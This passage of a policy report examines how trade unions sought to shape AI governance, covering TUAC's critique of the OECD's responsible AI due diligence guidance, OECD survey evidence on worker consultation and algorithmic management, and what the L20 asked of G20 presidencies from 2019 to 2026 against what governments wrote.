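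Finally, TUAC argued that the guidance limits engagement to information-sharing and consultation, and doesn't mention stakeholders monitoring risks or helping decide how to mitigate them. This is only partly true. The OECD suggests a plan that lets stakeholders, including unions, "assess and monitor" how a company carries out its due diligence. It also suggests consulting affected people to "devise appropriate actions" against harm. But management still makes the decision. The guidance gives unions no right to refuse or delay a system, and it never mentions collective bargaining, an omission TUAC also criticised.

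The guidance names trade unions repeatedly, which the AI Principles never do. TUAC may have secured those references through its comments, but the drafters could also have taken them from earlier OECD texts on business conduct. On the three-step test of influence, unions had access and some of the wording matches what they asked for, but it is unclear whether it is there because of them.

### The case for a risk-agnostic text

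The OECD's main argument is that knowledge of AI risks will keep changing, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. It also points out that different companies, such as a hospital and an advertising agency, face different risks, and that each should set its own priorities.

Multinationals have another reason to want flexibility. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's AI policy website, notes that countries define risk management differently and that the growing number of frameworks makes compliance more complex. The guidance therefore includes, at each step, a table of related provisions in other frameworks, from the EU AI Act to Singapore's testing framework. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP) praised the guidance's fit with different national laws. The OECD article says that all OECD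 members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. A text that ranked particular harms might well have attracted less support. Lists also carry a practical danger, because a company can treat anything that isn't on one as safe.

These are good arguments against a closed list, but they are much weaker against an open list of well-known risks, which the OECD could have put in an annex and updated separately. Risks to workers were already known before 2026. The Business and Finance Outlook (OECD, 2021) had a chapter on AI's effects on human rights and on due diligence by companies. In 2023 the OECD warned that AI could build human biases into workplace decisions, and that it was often unclear who was responsible when something went wrong.

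The OECD also applied its own approach unevenly. The guidance has a full box on risks to data, which covers the poisoning of training data, several kinds of attack on a model and ways to assess a system's vulnerability. Another box deals with the origin of digital content. The OECD could have included a similar box on algorithmic management without making the text less flexible.

The OECD planned to launch an online tool in 2026 that may correct some of this. OECD Watch expects it to include models for applying the guidance to specific risks and groups of users. If it includes detailed models for hiring and monitoring, TUAC's main objection will be much weaker. In *India AI Summit* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) welcomed the guidance as a practical tool, particularly if the OECD keeps adding real examples. OECD Watch was disappointed with the text for much the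 same reason as TUAC, but it still recommends citing the guidance in complaints.

### Catastrophic risks in the guidance

The guidance treats catastrophic risks much as it treats risks at work, though in more technical detail. Its list of potentially high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including how AI can make weapons easier to develop. The OECD drew the list from the EU AI Act and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI. The guidance's tables also refer companies to the EU's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer would have to follow such references to learn how to test a model for help with bioweapons.

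The guidance does include several measures that researchers have proposed for frontier AI:

- Developers should consider training a smaller or weaker model if they are not confident that they can train the planned one safely.
- They should protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.
- They should have ways to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.
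- They should stop development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until they can manage the risk.

The guidance does not mention loss of control over AI by name, although its provisions on deactivation and on techniques for aligning AI are relevant to it. The larger weakness is its method for setting priorities. Companies should rank risks by likelihood and by severity, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. Human extinction would rank highest on all three measures of severity, but the developer estimates the likelihood itself and chooses its own threshold for acceptable risk. If one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but milder, the company should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant. A developer that thinks catastrophe very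 improbable could therefore follow the process and still do little about it.

This resembles the problem TUAC identified for workers, since in both cases the company whose conduct is in question decides which risks matter most. TUAC's critique did not mention catastrophic risk, but an open list with minimum measures for each risk would have helped with both problems.

### A worked example: software that predicts organising

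In a hypothetical case, staff at a multinational's warehouse have begun to form a union. The company uses software that scans internal messages and scores employees for negative attitudes. Within a month, the company dismisses three of the organisers. The union suspects that the scores led to the dismissals but has no proof.

In a very similar scenario from the OECD, Company X sells software that monitors cameras, emails and internal chat, and flags workers who often criticise their employer. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for union-busting, uses the results to help decide whom to dismiss for organising. The OECD treats Company A as causing the harm and Company X as contributing to it.

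The union could base its complaint on several provisions:

- **Freedom to organise.** Under the Guidelines, the company should not interfere with workers' choice to join a union.
- **Assessment.** The company should have considered the risks of AI used to manage staff and consulted the workers it affects.
- **Disclosure.** The guidance suggests telling workers about the design and intended use of the system.
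- **Remedy.** If the company caused the harm, it should try to restore the organisers to the position they would otherwise have been in.

The complaint about assessment may be the easiest to support. The union would need internal records to show why the organisers lost their jobs, but it already knows whether anyone consulted it about the software. Because the Guidelines cover potential as well as actual harm, the union can argue that the company failed to do due diligence even if the link between the software and the dismissals remains uncertain.

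A case against the software vendor would be harder to make. In a variation on the scenario, a university obtains the same product for research, then uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The OECD concludes that the vendor did not contribute substantially, because the stated use was unlikely to cause harm and nothing suggested that the university was a risky customer. The union would therefore need evidence about the product's purpose and safeguards, and about the employer's record at the time of the sale, including any history of union-busting.

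The union could file with the National Contact Point in the country where the warehouse is or where the parent company is based. If the vendor is a multinational based elsewhere, the union could bring a case against it in its home country. The OECD says the contact points can use the AI guidance to inform their decisions, so the union should cite the surveillance scenario directly. But mediation is voluntary, so the company could refuse to take part. It could also claim commercial confidentiality for details of the software, although the OECD expects companies to try in good faith to engage.

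A National Contact Point cannot order the company to reinstate the organisers, but a court or labour authority may be able to, depending on national law. The union should check the deadlines for a legal claim before relying on mediation. A data protection authority may also be able to investigate the scanning of messages. The OECD complaint would be most useful alongside these routes, especially if the parent company or the vendor is outside the jurisdiction of local courts.

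## What OECD surveys show about AI and worker consultation

TUAC wants governments to make employers negotiate over AI, partly on the grounds that AI works better for staff and companies when workers have a say in how employers introduce it. OECD surveys show better reported results at companies that consult workers, but they cannot show that consultation is the reason.

### The 2022 surveys of finance and manufacturing

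The OECD commissioned two surveys between mid-January and mid-February 2022 and published the results in 2023. They covered finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness*, a chapter of the OECD's 2023 Employment Outlook, describes the method. Managers at 2,053 firms with at least 20 employees answered one survey by telephone. The other was completed online by 5,334 workers from panels of people paid to take surveys.

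Among workers who used AI, about 63% said it had made their job more enjoyable, and just over half said it had improved their mental health. Nearly three in five said it gave them more control over the order of their tasks, while one in five said it gave them less. Among employers, 57% in finance and 63% in manufacturing said AI had raised worker productivity. But about two in five workers expected AI to lower wages over the next ten years. Among workers whose employers used AI to collect data about them, 58% in finance and 51% in manufacturing worried that this would lead to decisions biased against them, according to the OECD's *AI and work*.

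Among workers who said that AI managed them, 85% in finance and 76% in manufacturing said AI had increased their pace of work. This group made up only about 6% of workers in finance and 7% in manufacturing.

| Who answered | Faster pace, finance | Faster pace, manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 75% | 77% |
| Workers under algorithmic management | 85% | 76% |
| Other AI users | 74% | 78% |

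Algorithmic management was therefore associated with a faster pace of work in finance, but there was almost no such association in manufacturing. The group reporting algorithmic management was small, probably fewer than 400 people across seven countries, and included only those who knew that software was helping to manage them. The OECD did not ask in that question whether workers welcomed the faster pace, so a clerk who finishes a report sooner with a better tool could give the same answer as a warehouse picker racing a timer.

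The surveys predate the wide use of generative AI, so their results are best read as a baseline. OpenAI released ChatGPT about nine months after they ended, and the most common uses of AI that workers and firms reported were data analysis, fraud detection, production and maintenance. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reported that by August 2026, 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey were using AI at work at least once a week. Employers' answers have changed too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. That survey included firms without AI, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 figures, but it suggests that the early adopters of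 2022 were unusual.

### Better results at companies that consult

The most important finding for unions comes from another chapter of the Outlook, *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023). Companies that had consulted workers or their representatives about new technology were 9 percentage points more likely than other companies to say that AI had improved health and safety. The chapter's text attributes these answers to workers, but according to the note under the chart, employers answered both questions.

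This weakens the finding, because a manager who wants to present the company well may say both that it consults workers and that AI has made it safer. The consultation question was also broad, covering "new technologies" in general, so a "yes" could mean months of talks with a union or one staff meeting about a new payroll system.

Even if every answer was accurate, the 9-point gap in the OECD's data may arise because better employers both consult more and use AI more carefully. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all employers are careful and half are careless, and that consultation makes no difference to safety. Of the careful employers, 70% consult and 70% see safety improve. Of the careless ones, 40% consult and 40% see an improvement. Then 59% of the employers that consult would report better safety, against 50% of those that don't, which is also a gap of 9 points.

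Cazes says that the analysis cannot establish causality, and that being consulted may make people think better of AI even if little has changed. Lane, Williams and Broecke, who reported the survey in *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), were also careful, writing in the abstract that consultation was "associated with" better outcomes. Later OECD texts were less cautious. In the editorial that opens the Outlook, Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director for employment, wrote that outcomes "are better" where employers discuss new technology with workers. A 2025 OECD slide listed this as fact among its recommendations.

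Cazes also used a much larger survey, in which the EU's workplace safety agency questioned 45,420 establishments in 33 countries in 2019. The survey distinguished between union representatives, safety representatives and works councils, the bodies that employees elect to deal with management. She compared establishments that used AI with those that didn't, and found that the difference was slightly larger where workers had representatives. AI use was associated with a drop in exposure to heavy loads that was 3 percentage points bigger where there was a works council and 4 points bigger where there was a safety representative or committee. The drop in exposure to loud noise was also bigger where there were union representatives or safety representatives.

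This method accounts for the possibility that workplaces with representatives are safer in general. But it uses a loose definition of AI, which includes any computer that sets the pace of work and any wearable device. Where employers used software to monitor performance, representation was also unexpectedly associated with more repetitive arm movements. Cazes took this as a sign that cause and effect might run in reverse, with poor conditions leading workers to organise.

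Earlier OECD research further complicates the unions' argument. Working conditions were better at firms where staff could talk to managers directly, whether or not they also had representatives. Firms where representatives were the only channel did no better than firms with no channel. Cazes suggests that such firms may have had bad labour relations to begin with. This is reasonable, but existing labour relations could also explain the results that favour unions.

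The evidence is thinner still on pay, where bargaining might be expected to matter most. OECD researchers also interviewed people at 90 firms that had adopted AI. In 84% of these case studies, the wages of the workers most affected had not changed. The increases tended to be in Austria, where the OECD notes that collective bargaining over such matters can be strong. This pattern fits the unions' case, but it is only a lead for further study because it comes from a few Austrian firms, which the researchers had recruited partly through their own contacts.

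### Newer surveys, in 2025 and 2026

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (February 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, from shift scheduling to checks on the tone of phone calls, whether or not the tools used AI.

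In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. American firms also used more of them, with over three-quarters of managers reporting ten or more of the 15. According to an OECD policy brief on the survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern. The most common concern, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, while 27% said the tools did not adequately protect workers' health.

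Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, according to their managers. In the same brief, the OECD recommends consultation but calls for more research on how well this and other safeguards work. The survey doesn't show whether consultation helps, and it includes no answers from workers to compare with the managers'. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues at the European Commission instead surveyed the working-age population of all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025 about digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

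The OECD repeated its 2022 surveys in 2026 on a much larger scale, with over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. It lists 13 countries, including Australia, Israel, Italy and Spain, and says the surveys cover more industries. Canada and France, two of the original seven countries, are not on the list. Their absence and the new questionnaires will make comparisons with 2022 harder.

The first results came out in December 2026 in the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, a brief on jobs, hiring and job security. Few firms said AI had played a major part in cutting staff, though the risks looked greater for early-career and low-skilled workers and at large employers. Of the employers using AI, 39% had increased their workforce over the past year and 11% had reduced it, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Growing firms may be more likely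 to buy AI, so these figures, like those on consultation, do not establish cause and effect. With 22,000 workers surveyed, however, the OECD could now check whether workers themselves report better results where their employer consulted them.

The ILO and the OECD have also gathered examples through the Global Deal, their partnership on social dialogue. In 2024 a focus group looked at cases such as UNI Global Union's database of 23 collective agreements on AI and algorithmic management, according to the OECD's *Social dialogue and AI*. Union negotiators can use these cases to see what a clause on AI might contain. But the group was looking for good practice, so its cases cannot show how often such clauses work.

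### How TUAC and employers used the findings

TUAC responded to the Outlook in July 2023. It rightly warned that the surveys could have "strong positive biases" because they had reached only workers who had internet access and still had their jobs after AI arrived (TUAC, 2023). It also thought the OECD's tone too optimistic in places.

TUAC was less strict with findings that suited it. It wrote that the share of workers reporting a faster pace "rises" to 85% and 76% among those managed by AI, although the manufacturing figure is one percentage point lower than the figure for all AI users. It also said that workplaces with AI and worker representation were "much less likely" to expose people to heavy loads, long hours or loud noise, but the differences for heavy loads were 3 and 4 percentage points. TUAC also left out Cazes's warnings about causality.

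The 2025 survey gave TUAC stronger evidence. In TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), Veronica Nilsson pointed out that managers had raised concerns about workers' health. TUAC also noted that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations, compared with 6% in Europe. It added that although 63% of firms "claim to consult workers", they mainly consulted managers. TUAC's objection to employers' claims about consultation is fair, but it applies equally to the 9-point gap from 2022, which also relies on such claims.

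TUAC cited Nordic research that found algorithmic management did less harm when workers had real influence over company decisions. Such influence is closer to what unions are asking for than the consultation measured in surveys. But Nordic workplaces differ from others in their laws, union membership and levels of trust, so it's hard to know how much of the benefit would carry over to a workplace such as an American warehouse.

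TUAC and BIAC discussed these issues at their joint roundtable in June 2025. TUAC's (2025) account relies more on examples than on survey results. It describes a partnership between the AFL-CIO and Microsoft that gives workers a voice in developing AI. It also describes the Norwegian system, in which collective agreements can require worker representation when a company adopts AI. TUAC's president, Liz Shuler, argued that workers have "valuable insight" because they use the technology every day. Unions asked governments to require consultation on AI and asked the OECD for concrete guidance on how to do it. TUAC does not report what the business side argued.

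Employers' organisations have tended to stress other parts of the evidence. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE), which is separate from BIAC, began its summary of the 2022 survey with the benefits for job satisfaction, health and wages, although the OECD had found that AI had barely changed the pay of most people who used it. But the IOE also described collective bargaining and social dialogue as key to the transition, so the two sides agree on consultation in principle.

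BIAC's priority is skills. When the OECD published its 2026 Employment Outlook, Bettina Schaller, who chairs BIAC's employment committee, called for targeted training and "more flexible and predictable labour market frameworks" in Business at OECD's *Closing the skills gap crucial to the business community*. Unions and employers had differed in the same way in 2022, when the OECD sent them a questionnaire on AI through TUAC and BIAC. Cazes reports that the 14 union confederations that replied were most worried about ethical issues, and the six employers' confederations about new skill requirements. An employer can support talks with staff about training and still oppose a legal duty to negotiate over whether to install a monitoring system.

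### What would settle the causal question

The best test would be an experiment. The OECD describes a useful model, in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer support staff a generative AI tool in stages. They compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not yet have it, and found that it raised the number of calls resolved per hour by 14%.

Researchers could study consultation in a similar way. If a company planned to install the same scheduling software in each of its many warehouses, researchers could randomly choose which sites consult workers before installation and which follow the company's usual procedure. All the sites would get the same training, so that differences in training could not explain the results. The researchers would then compare injuries, sick leave, staff turnover and output from company records, and interview workers, including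 those who had left. Company records matter because consultation could improve workers' opinion of the software without making their work safer.

Such a trial would have to be large. If half the workers at ordinary sites report an improvement, detecting a 9-point difference with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 480 workers in each group, and a 4-point difference about 2,450. The trial would actually need more workers than this, because workers at the same site tend to have similar experiences.

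It would also be hard to arrange. Where the law already requires consultation, a company cannot skip it for an experiment, and employers who volunteer may be more open to unions than most. Researchers could instead study changes in the law. Germany, for example, recently gave works councils the right to call in an expert when their employer plans to introduce AI. Researchers could compare how conditions changed after the reform at firms with and without a works council, if the two groups had been following similar trends before it. That would answer a narrower question, how much expert advice helps a council that already exists.

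Neither study would fully test TUAC's current demand for a duty to negotiate. To do that, the researchers would need some of the warehouses in the experiment to bargain with a union until they reached an agreement on the software, and then compare them with the sites that only consulted.

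## What the Labour 20 asks for and what the G20 writes

The L20's main demand on AI at the G20 is a duty to negotiate over it, which TUAC also wants from OECD governments. G20 texts came closest to this demand in 2024, when Brazil held the presidency and a former union leader was its labour minister. In September 2026, under the US presidency, G20 governments agreed on nine objectives for AI and work that do not mention unions, collective bargaining or social dialogue.

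### How the L20 lobbies

The L20 times its statements to the G20 calendar. In 2020, when Saudi Arabia chaired the G20, they began with a list of priorities on 3 February and ended with a statement to the leaders on 23 October, according to the University of Toronto archive.

These papers address two groups of officials. The Employment Working Group, staffed by labour ministries, drafts the labour ministers' declaration. The sherpas, who represent the heads of government, negotiate the leaders' declaration. According to G20 Brasil's *Labour (L20)*, the L20 conveys the union movement's messages in the employment consultations. The L20 has also lobbied the sherpas directly, for instance with a briefing note in December 2014.

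The L20 usually adopts the host's wording. *Building a just world and a sustainable planet* (L20, 2024) took its title from Brazil's motto for its presidency, and G20 (2024) leaders used the same phrase in the first paragraph of their Rio de Janeiro declaration. A search for matching wording would find this phrase in both texts, but both sides took it from the Brazilian government.

The L20 also holds a summit just before the labour ministers meet. In 2024 union leaders met in Fortaleza on 23 and 24 July, and the ministers met on 25 and 26 July. The ministers' meeting opened with a forum on just transition where L20 members could talk to the ministers, according to TUAC's *G20 LEMM declaration aligns with trade union demands* (LEMM stands for the labour and employment ministers' meeting). This gave unions good access, but it came late, since the Employment Working Group began its final technical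 meeting on the same day as the L20 summit, according to G20 Brasil's *Workers are a fundamental pillar of society* (2024). Unions probably had a better chance of changing the draft through their written statement and the earlier consultations.

This route gives unions access to labour ministries, but digital and technology ministries write most of the G20's texts on AI. The L20 (2019) asked for labour representation at other ministers' meetings and at the leaders' summit, so unions had noticed the problem by then.

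### The L20's demands on AI since 2019

In that 2019 statement, for the labour ministers' meeting in Matsuyama, Japan, the L20 asked for workers' representation when employers introduce new technology, and for protection against surveillance and "often discriminating algorithmically generated decisions". It did not use the term "artificial intelligence". It also asked the G20 to start work on an international standard on personal data, including workers' data. The L20 wanted this work to start outside the World Trade Organization, because unions feared that governments in trade talks there would bargain away their power to regulate the digital economy.

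The L20 (2022) statement to leaders mentioned AI by name only as part of a list, in a call to "regulate workplace AI application".

The demand became much more specific in 2024. The L20 (2024) asked labour ministers to guarantee unions a "right to negotiate over the introduction" of AI, automation and robotics, and over the effects of AI on job security, health and safety, and pay. It asked more generally, in its statement to the leaders that year, for bargaining and social dialogue as part of a just transition to digital technology.

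That September the L20 also joined the engagement groups for civil society (C20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) in a statement on AI as a whole. They launched it on 10 September after months of work, according to T20 Brasil's *São Luís Declaration* (2024). In their joint *São Luís Declaration* (2024), the four groups wrote that AI could be "pivotal" for the United Nations' development goals if people make it safe, secure and trustworthy. The L20's own statements tend to focus on the risks.

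The L20 (2025) statement to labour ministers, written for South Africa's presidency, has the most detailed demands:

- **Stopping harmful systems.** Governments should provide for the discontinuation of algorithms and high-risk AI systems that violate fundamental rights at work.
- **Human control.** People should have the authority to override automated decisions.
- **Bargaining.** Employers should inform and consult unions regularly, and collective bargaining must be part of introducing and using algorithms.
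- **Surveillance.** Monitoring should require workers' prior, informed and uncoerced consent.
- **The AI supply chain.** Protection should cover everyone from AI engineers to data labellers and content moderators.
- **Welfare benefits.** Where algorithms allocate social security, there should be human oversight and a quick way to appeal.

Over six years, the L20 went from requesting representation to demanding bargaining, and from seeking protection against unfair algorithms to demanding that they be switched off. It did not explain who would order an employer to stop using a system. It may have meant labour inspectors, since it called for stronger inspection, but in many countries they would need new legal powers and technical training to do this.

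The L20's requests to the leaders were again less detailed. Its *Fostering Solidarity, Equality and Sustainability through a New Social Contract* (2025) called for "rights-based regulatory frameworks" and said that social dialogue and bargaining must be central to the governance of AI at work. It also asked governments to consider AI's environmental impact and to support a strong ILO convention on platform work that includes protection from algorithmic management.

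Some union leaders want to bargain with technology companies as well as employers. FES quotes Jose Enrique Onate Vera, of the Mexican union federation UNT, as saying of the multinational technology companies, "We must negotiate with them." A retailer's staff can bargain with the retailer over its scheduling software, but they have no bargaining relationship with the company that trained the underlying model.

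According to TUAC's summary, by March 2026 the L20 was asking for "strong rules on artificial intelligence and technology to protect jobs, rights, privacy and democracy". All these demands concern AI in work, public services and the economy, not catastrophic risk from frontier models.

### What governments wrote, from 2019 to 2026

| Presidency | What unions wanted | What the G20 wrote | Main gap |
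|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2019 | Representation when employers introduce technology; limits on surveillance | G20 AI Principles: a "fair transition", "including through social dialogue" | No mention of bargaining; ministers only took note of this part |
| India, 2023 | Recognition of workers' rights and of the role of unions | Leaders' declaration: social protection and conditions for platform workers | Nothing of substance on workers' rights or unions, according to the ITUC |
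| Brazil, 2024 | A right to negotiate over AI | Labour ministers: "involving workers and trade unions" in the digital transition; support for bargaining | A policy priority, not a right |
| South Africa, 2025 | Bargaining over algorithms; power to override and stop them | Presidency text: AI at work needs "sufficient policy and regulatory attention" | Each country decides what to do |
| South Africa, 2025 | A place for workers in AI governance | AI task force: data, research, public services and development | No mention of workers or unions |
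| United States, 2026 | Strong rules on AI; stronger bargaining | AI Prosperity Objectives: skills, "employer-paid training", "clear communication" | No unions, bargaining or social dialogue |

The G20 AI Principles follow the OECD AI Principles, so their phrase on social dialogue came from the OECD. In June 2019, G20 ministers supported the section on values for the people who develop and use AI, but only took note of the section advising governments, which includes the phrase on social dialogue and the fair transition. The L20's statement to labour ministers came out in July, too late to affect this text. Unions' best chance to influence it had been through TUAC's seats in the OECD expert group.

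### India and the choice of a union partner

Under India's presidency in 2023, the argument was about who could speak for workers. The Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh (BMS), a union federation from the same Hindu nationalist movement as Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, chaired the L20 that year. In the ITUC's *G20 India*, Luc Triangle accused the government of trying to "sideline the legitimate trade union movement" in favour of the BMS, which he called a "Hindu nationalist labour front".

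The ITUC had an interest in this dispute because the BMS is not affiliated with it. The BMS describes itself as India's largest union federation, and the government could argue that a host should work with its country's biggest union. But the L20 is supposed to represent workers from all G20 countries, and the ITUC and TUAC usually coordinate it. The episode suggests that a government can weaken international unions' access by backing a friendlier union, without abolishing the L20.

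The ITUC called the leaders' summit "woeful" but acknowledged some positive language on social protection, gender equality and platform work. Labour ministers had met in Indore in July. The G20 Research Group's *G20 Meetings of Labour and Employment Ministers* lists an outcome document and a chair's summary from that meeting, whereas the ministers' meeting under Brazil a year later produced a full declaration.

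### Brazil and the strongest text

The 2024 labour ministers' declaration was the most favourable to unions. In an annex on inequality, the ministers wrote that falling union membership and bargaining coverage had weakened workers' bargaining power and contributed to rising inequality in most G20 countries (G20, 2024). Their priorities included strengthening bargaining and involving "workers and trade unions" in developing and implementing the digital and energy transitions.

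In *G20 LEMM Declaration Aligns With Trade Union Demands*, the ITUC also welcomed the declaration's passages on the challenges of algorithmic management and on workers' rights in AI supply chains. The summary by the IOE, which represents employers, instead highlighted AI's potential for productivity and innovation, the need for human oversight, and workplace guidelines that would benefit both employers and employees.

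In November the leaders welcomed the labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI in the workplace, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of Leaders' Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at 2024 Brazil G20 Summit*. Blanchet (2024), a researcher at the University of São Paulo, gives the L20 a good deal of credit in *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that engagement groups "directly influenced" the language on AI ethics and social dialogue, and that the leaders adopted proposals for guidelines on AI at work from their discussions.

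This is weak evidence, because the article appeared on the Brazilian presidency's own website and cites neither a draft nor an official. Brazil's government also had its own reasons to want such language. President Lula rose to prominence as a union leader, and his labour minister, Luiz Marinho, once led the country's largest union federation. Marinho opened the L20 summit and the working group's final meeting. On the three-step test of influence, unions had access and much of the wording matched, but Brazil might well have proposed the same wording without them.

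Even a strongly worded G20 declaration may change little. The G20's members include Saudi Arabia, which bans trade unions, and China, which allows only a state-controlled federation. If both could accept a declaration in favour of collective bargaining, it can't have committed them to much. In 2019 the L20 complained that finance and labour ministers had agreed in 2013, under Russia's presidency, to promote collective bargaining and had not followed through. The TUAC's *G20 Brazil* (2024) statement welcomed the Rio declaration but called for concrete action. In 2025 the L20 was still asking governments to deliver on past commitments.

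### South Africa and the separate AI track

South Africa was also friendly to unions. Labour ministers met in George on 31 July 2025, two days after the L20 summit there, and adopted the Fancourt Declaration. In it they promised young people quality jobs, apprenticeships and lifelong learning, according to WorldSkills' *G20 Fancourt Declaration puts skills and inclusion at the heart of growth*. In a set of principles on structural change in the economy, the G20 also said that the effects of AI in the workplace "must receive sufficient policy and regulatory attention". This principle applies "in line with national circumstances", so governments could satisfy it with very different policies.

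The work on AI governance took place in a separate task force on AI, data governance and innovation. On 27 September the L20 met think tanks to discuss what that work was missing. The T20 and L20's *Outcomes Statement* (2025) concluded that the G20's digital economy processes "fail to centre worker issues". It rejected self-regulation by technology companies and called for companies to pay for retraining and for harm such as redundancies and more intense work. It also proposed a permanent joint working group on AI and labour rights, and research on a basic income grant for people whose work AI disrupts.

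The participants wanted their conclusions to feed directly into the G20's Digital Economy Working Group. But the chair of that group issued a statement two days later, on 29 September, and the AI task force issued its own on 30 September. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) covers African languages, deepfakes, computing power and the skills of civil servants, but not the effects of AI on workers. In it, the chair thanks the B20, the T20 and the M20, a media group, for taking up AI issues, but does not mention the L20.

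This is the clearest sign that recognition is not enough. The South African government had welcomed the L20, and unions had met the labour ministries of other G20 members. But other officials were writing the text on AI, and the unions had little influence over it. They held their own meeting on it too late to make a difference.

### What employers will sign

Joint statements with employers show which union demands employers can accept. The most useful is *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue* (2024), by the Labour 7 and the Business 7 (B7), the employers' group for the G7. The table compares it with what the L20 asked for in 2024 and 2025.

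| Union demand | In the joint statement with employers |
|---|---|
| Humans in control of AI | Kept |
| A role for unions in designing and monitoring AI at work | Kept, for unions and employers' organisations together |
| Information and consultation | Kept, as "appropriate consultations" with access to information and training |
| A fair share of the gains | Kept, including gains in productivity |
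| Bargaining over the introduction of AI | Reduced to respect for the general right to bargain |
| Consent to monitoring | Reduced to avoiding "extreme levels of monitoring or even illegal surveillance" |
| Authority to override automated decisions | Missing |
| An end to systems that violate rights | Missing |
| Protection for data labellers and content moderators | Missing |

Employers joined unions in asking governments for "regulatory frameworks" and for national and local bodies in which governments, employers and unions would monitor AI together. In return, the joint statement includes passages on innovation, help for small businesses and employers' intellectual property. But employers did not accept anything that would let workers or their unions block an AI system. The right to bargain appears only as one of the ILO's fundamental rights, which AI policies should respect. A company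 could recognise a union for pay talks and still install monitoring software without the union's agreement.

The two sides also wrote that recent surveys show better working conditions and higher productivity in workplaces that use AI and have worker representation. Employers' agreement makes this claim more useful politically, but it is not evidence that representation causes the differences, and the OECD's surveys do not establish that either.

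G7 labour ministers went further than the employers in two respects. In *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges*, adopted in Cagliari on 13 September 2024, they wrote that social dialogue and collective bargaining "can help to ensure" the safe adoption of AI at work. They also called for decent work and protection of rights for the people who label and review training data. Unions can therefore sometimes get more from sympathetic governments than from a joint text with employers.

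The ministers' action plan on AI, however, only offers "policy options for G7 members to consider". The ministers thanked the L7 and B7 for contributing to their discussions, but the joint statement welcomes the plan as already adopted, so the statement is not evidence that the two groups shaped the plan. The L7 and B7 offered to help track progress by reporting on company and sectoral agreements about AI.

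The B20 and L20 also issued a joint statement in 2024, as they do most years. According to the IOE's *B20-L20 Joint 2024 Statement to the G20* (2024), they stressed social dialogue as a tool for resilience and peace, and urged governments to invest in growth and decent jobs. When the IOE, which represents employers, presented the statement at the labour ministers' dinner in Fortaleza on 25 July, it also presented a report on AI readiness that it had produced with the consultancy Deloitte.

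### The 2026 objectives

The US presidency reduced the G20's agenda to deregulation, fossil fuels and AI, according to IndustriALL. It refused to recognise the L20 and convened no employment working group. The L20 still held an online meeting in early February, and then an event on inequality with South Africa's sherpa and the labour ministers of Brazil and Spain. Liz Shuler said the United States had taken "almost all labor and employment issues off the agenda". IndustriALL's assistant general secretary, Kemal Ozkan, promised a "counter-agenda" for later presidencies, beginning with Britain's in 2027.

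Business kept its official channel to the G20 and also met ministers directly. Private-sector representatives joined G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, North Carolina, at the end of August 2026 to discuss growth and innovation (G20 2026).

The main text on AI and work came from an innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which ended on 2 September. The Department of Commerce and the White House's science and technology office hosted the meeting. The AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026) set out nine aims that ministers "will seek to" pursue. Seven are about education, training or routes into AI jobs. One encourages governments to share information about how AI is changing occupations. The last promotes "clear communication regarding the deployment of AI in the workplace" and opportunities to learn new skills.

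Some of this would be useful to workers. The objectives support apprenticeships in many industries and reskilling throughout working life. Training for people at the start of their careers "may be tied to hiring commitments", which would help with the fall in entry-level hiring that TUAC warned about in June. The objectives also promote "employer-paid training", although TUAC had wanted a legal requirement for companies to invest in retraining.

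That last phrase shows why matching wording is weak evidence of influence. The L20 and the think tanks had asked in 2025 for companies to pay for reskilling, and a year later the G20 endorsed employer-paid training. If the United States had recognised the L20, unions might have claimed this as a success. But unions had no official access, so governments evidently had other reasons for including the phrase.

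The objectives give workers very little say in decisions about AI itself. An employer could provide "clear communication" by emailing staff the date new software will start to monitor them, which falls short even of consultation. The objectives refer to "human-centric" AI and to "fundamental freedoms", which could include the freedom to form a union, but they do not make that connection. They also acknowledge the G20 AI Principles of 2019, so a union could still argue that governments have not abandoned social dialogue.

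Companies can support the objectives by signing the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a short pledge form with a blank space for the signatory's name. Signatories promise "to put workers at the heart of this AI-driven transformation" and to invest in training "on a voluntary basis". The form sets no amount, deadline or reporting requirement and gives workers no part in deciding what training they need.

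### Would unions have changed the 2026 text?

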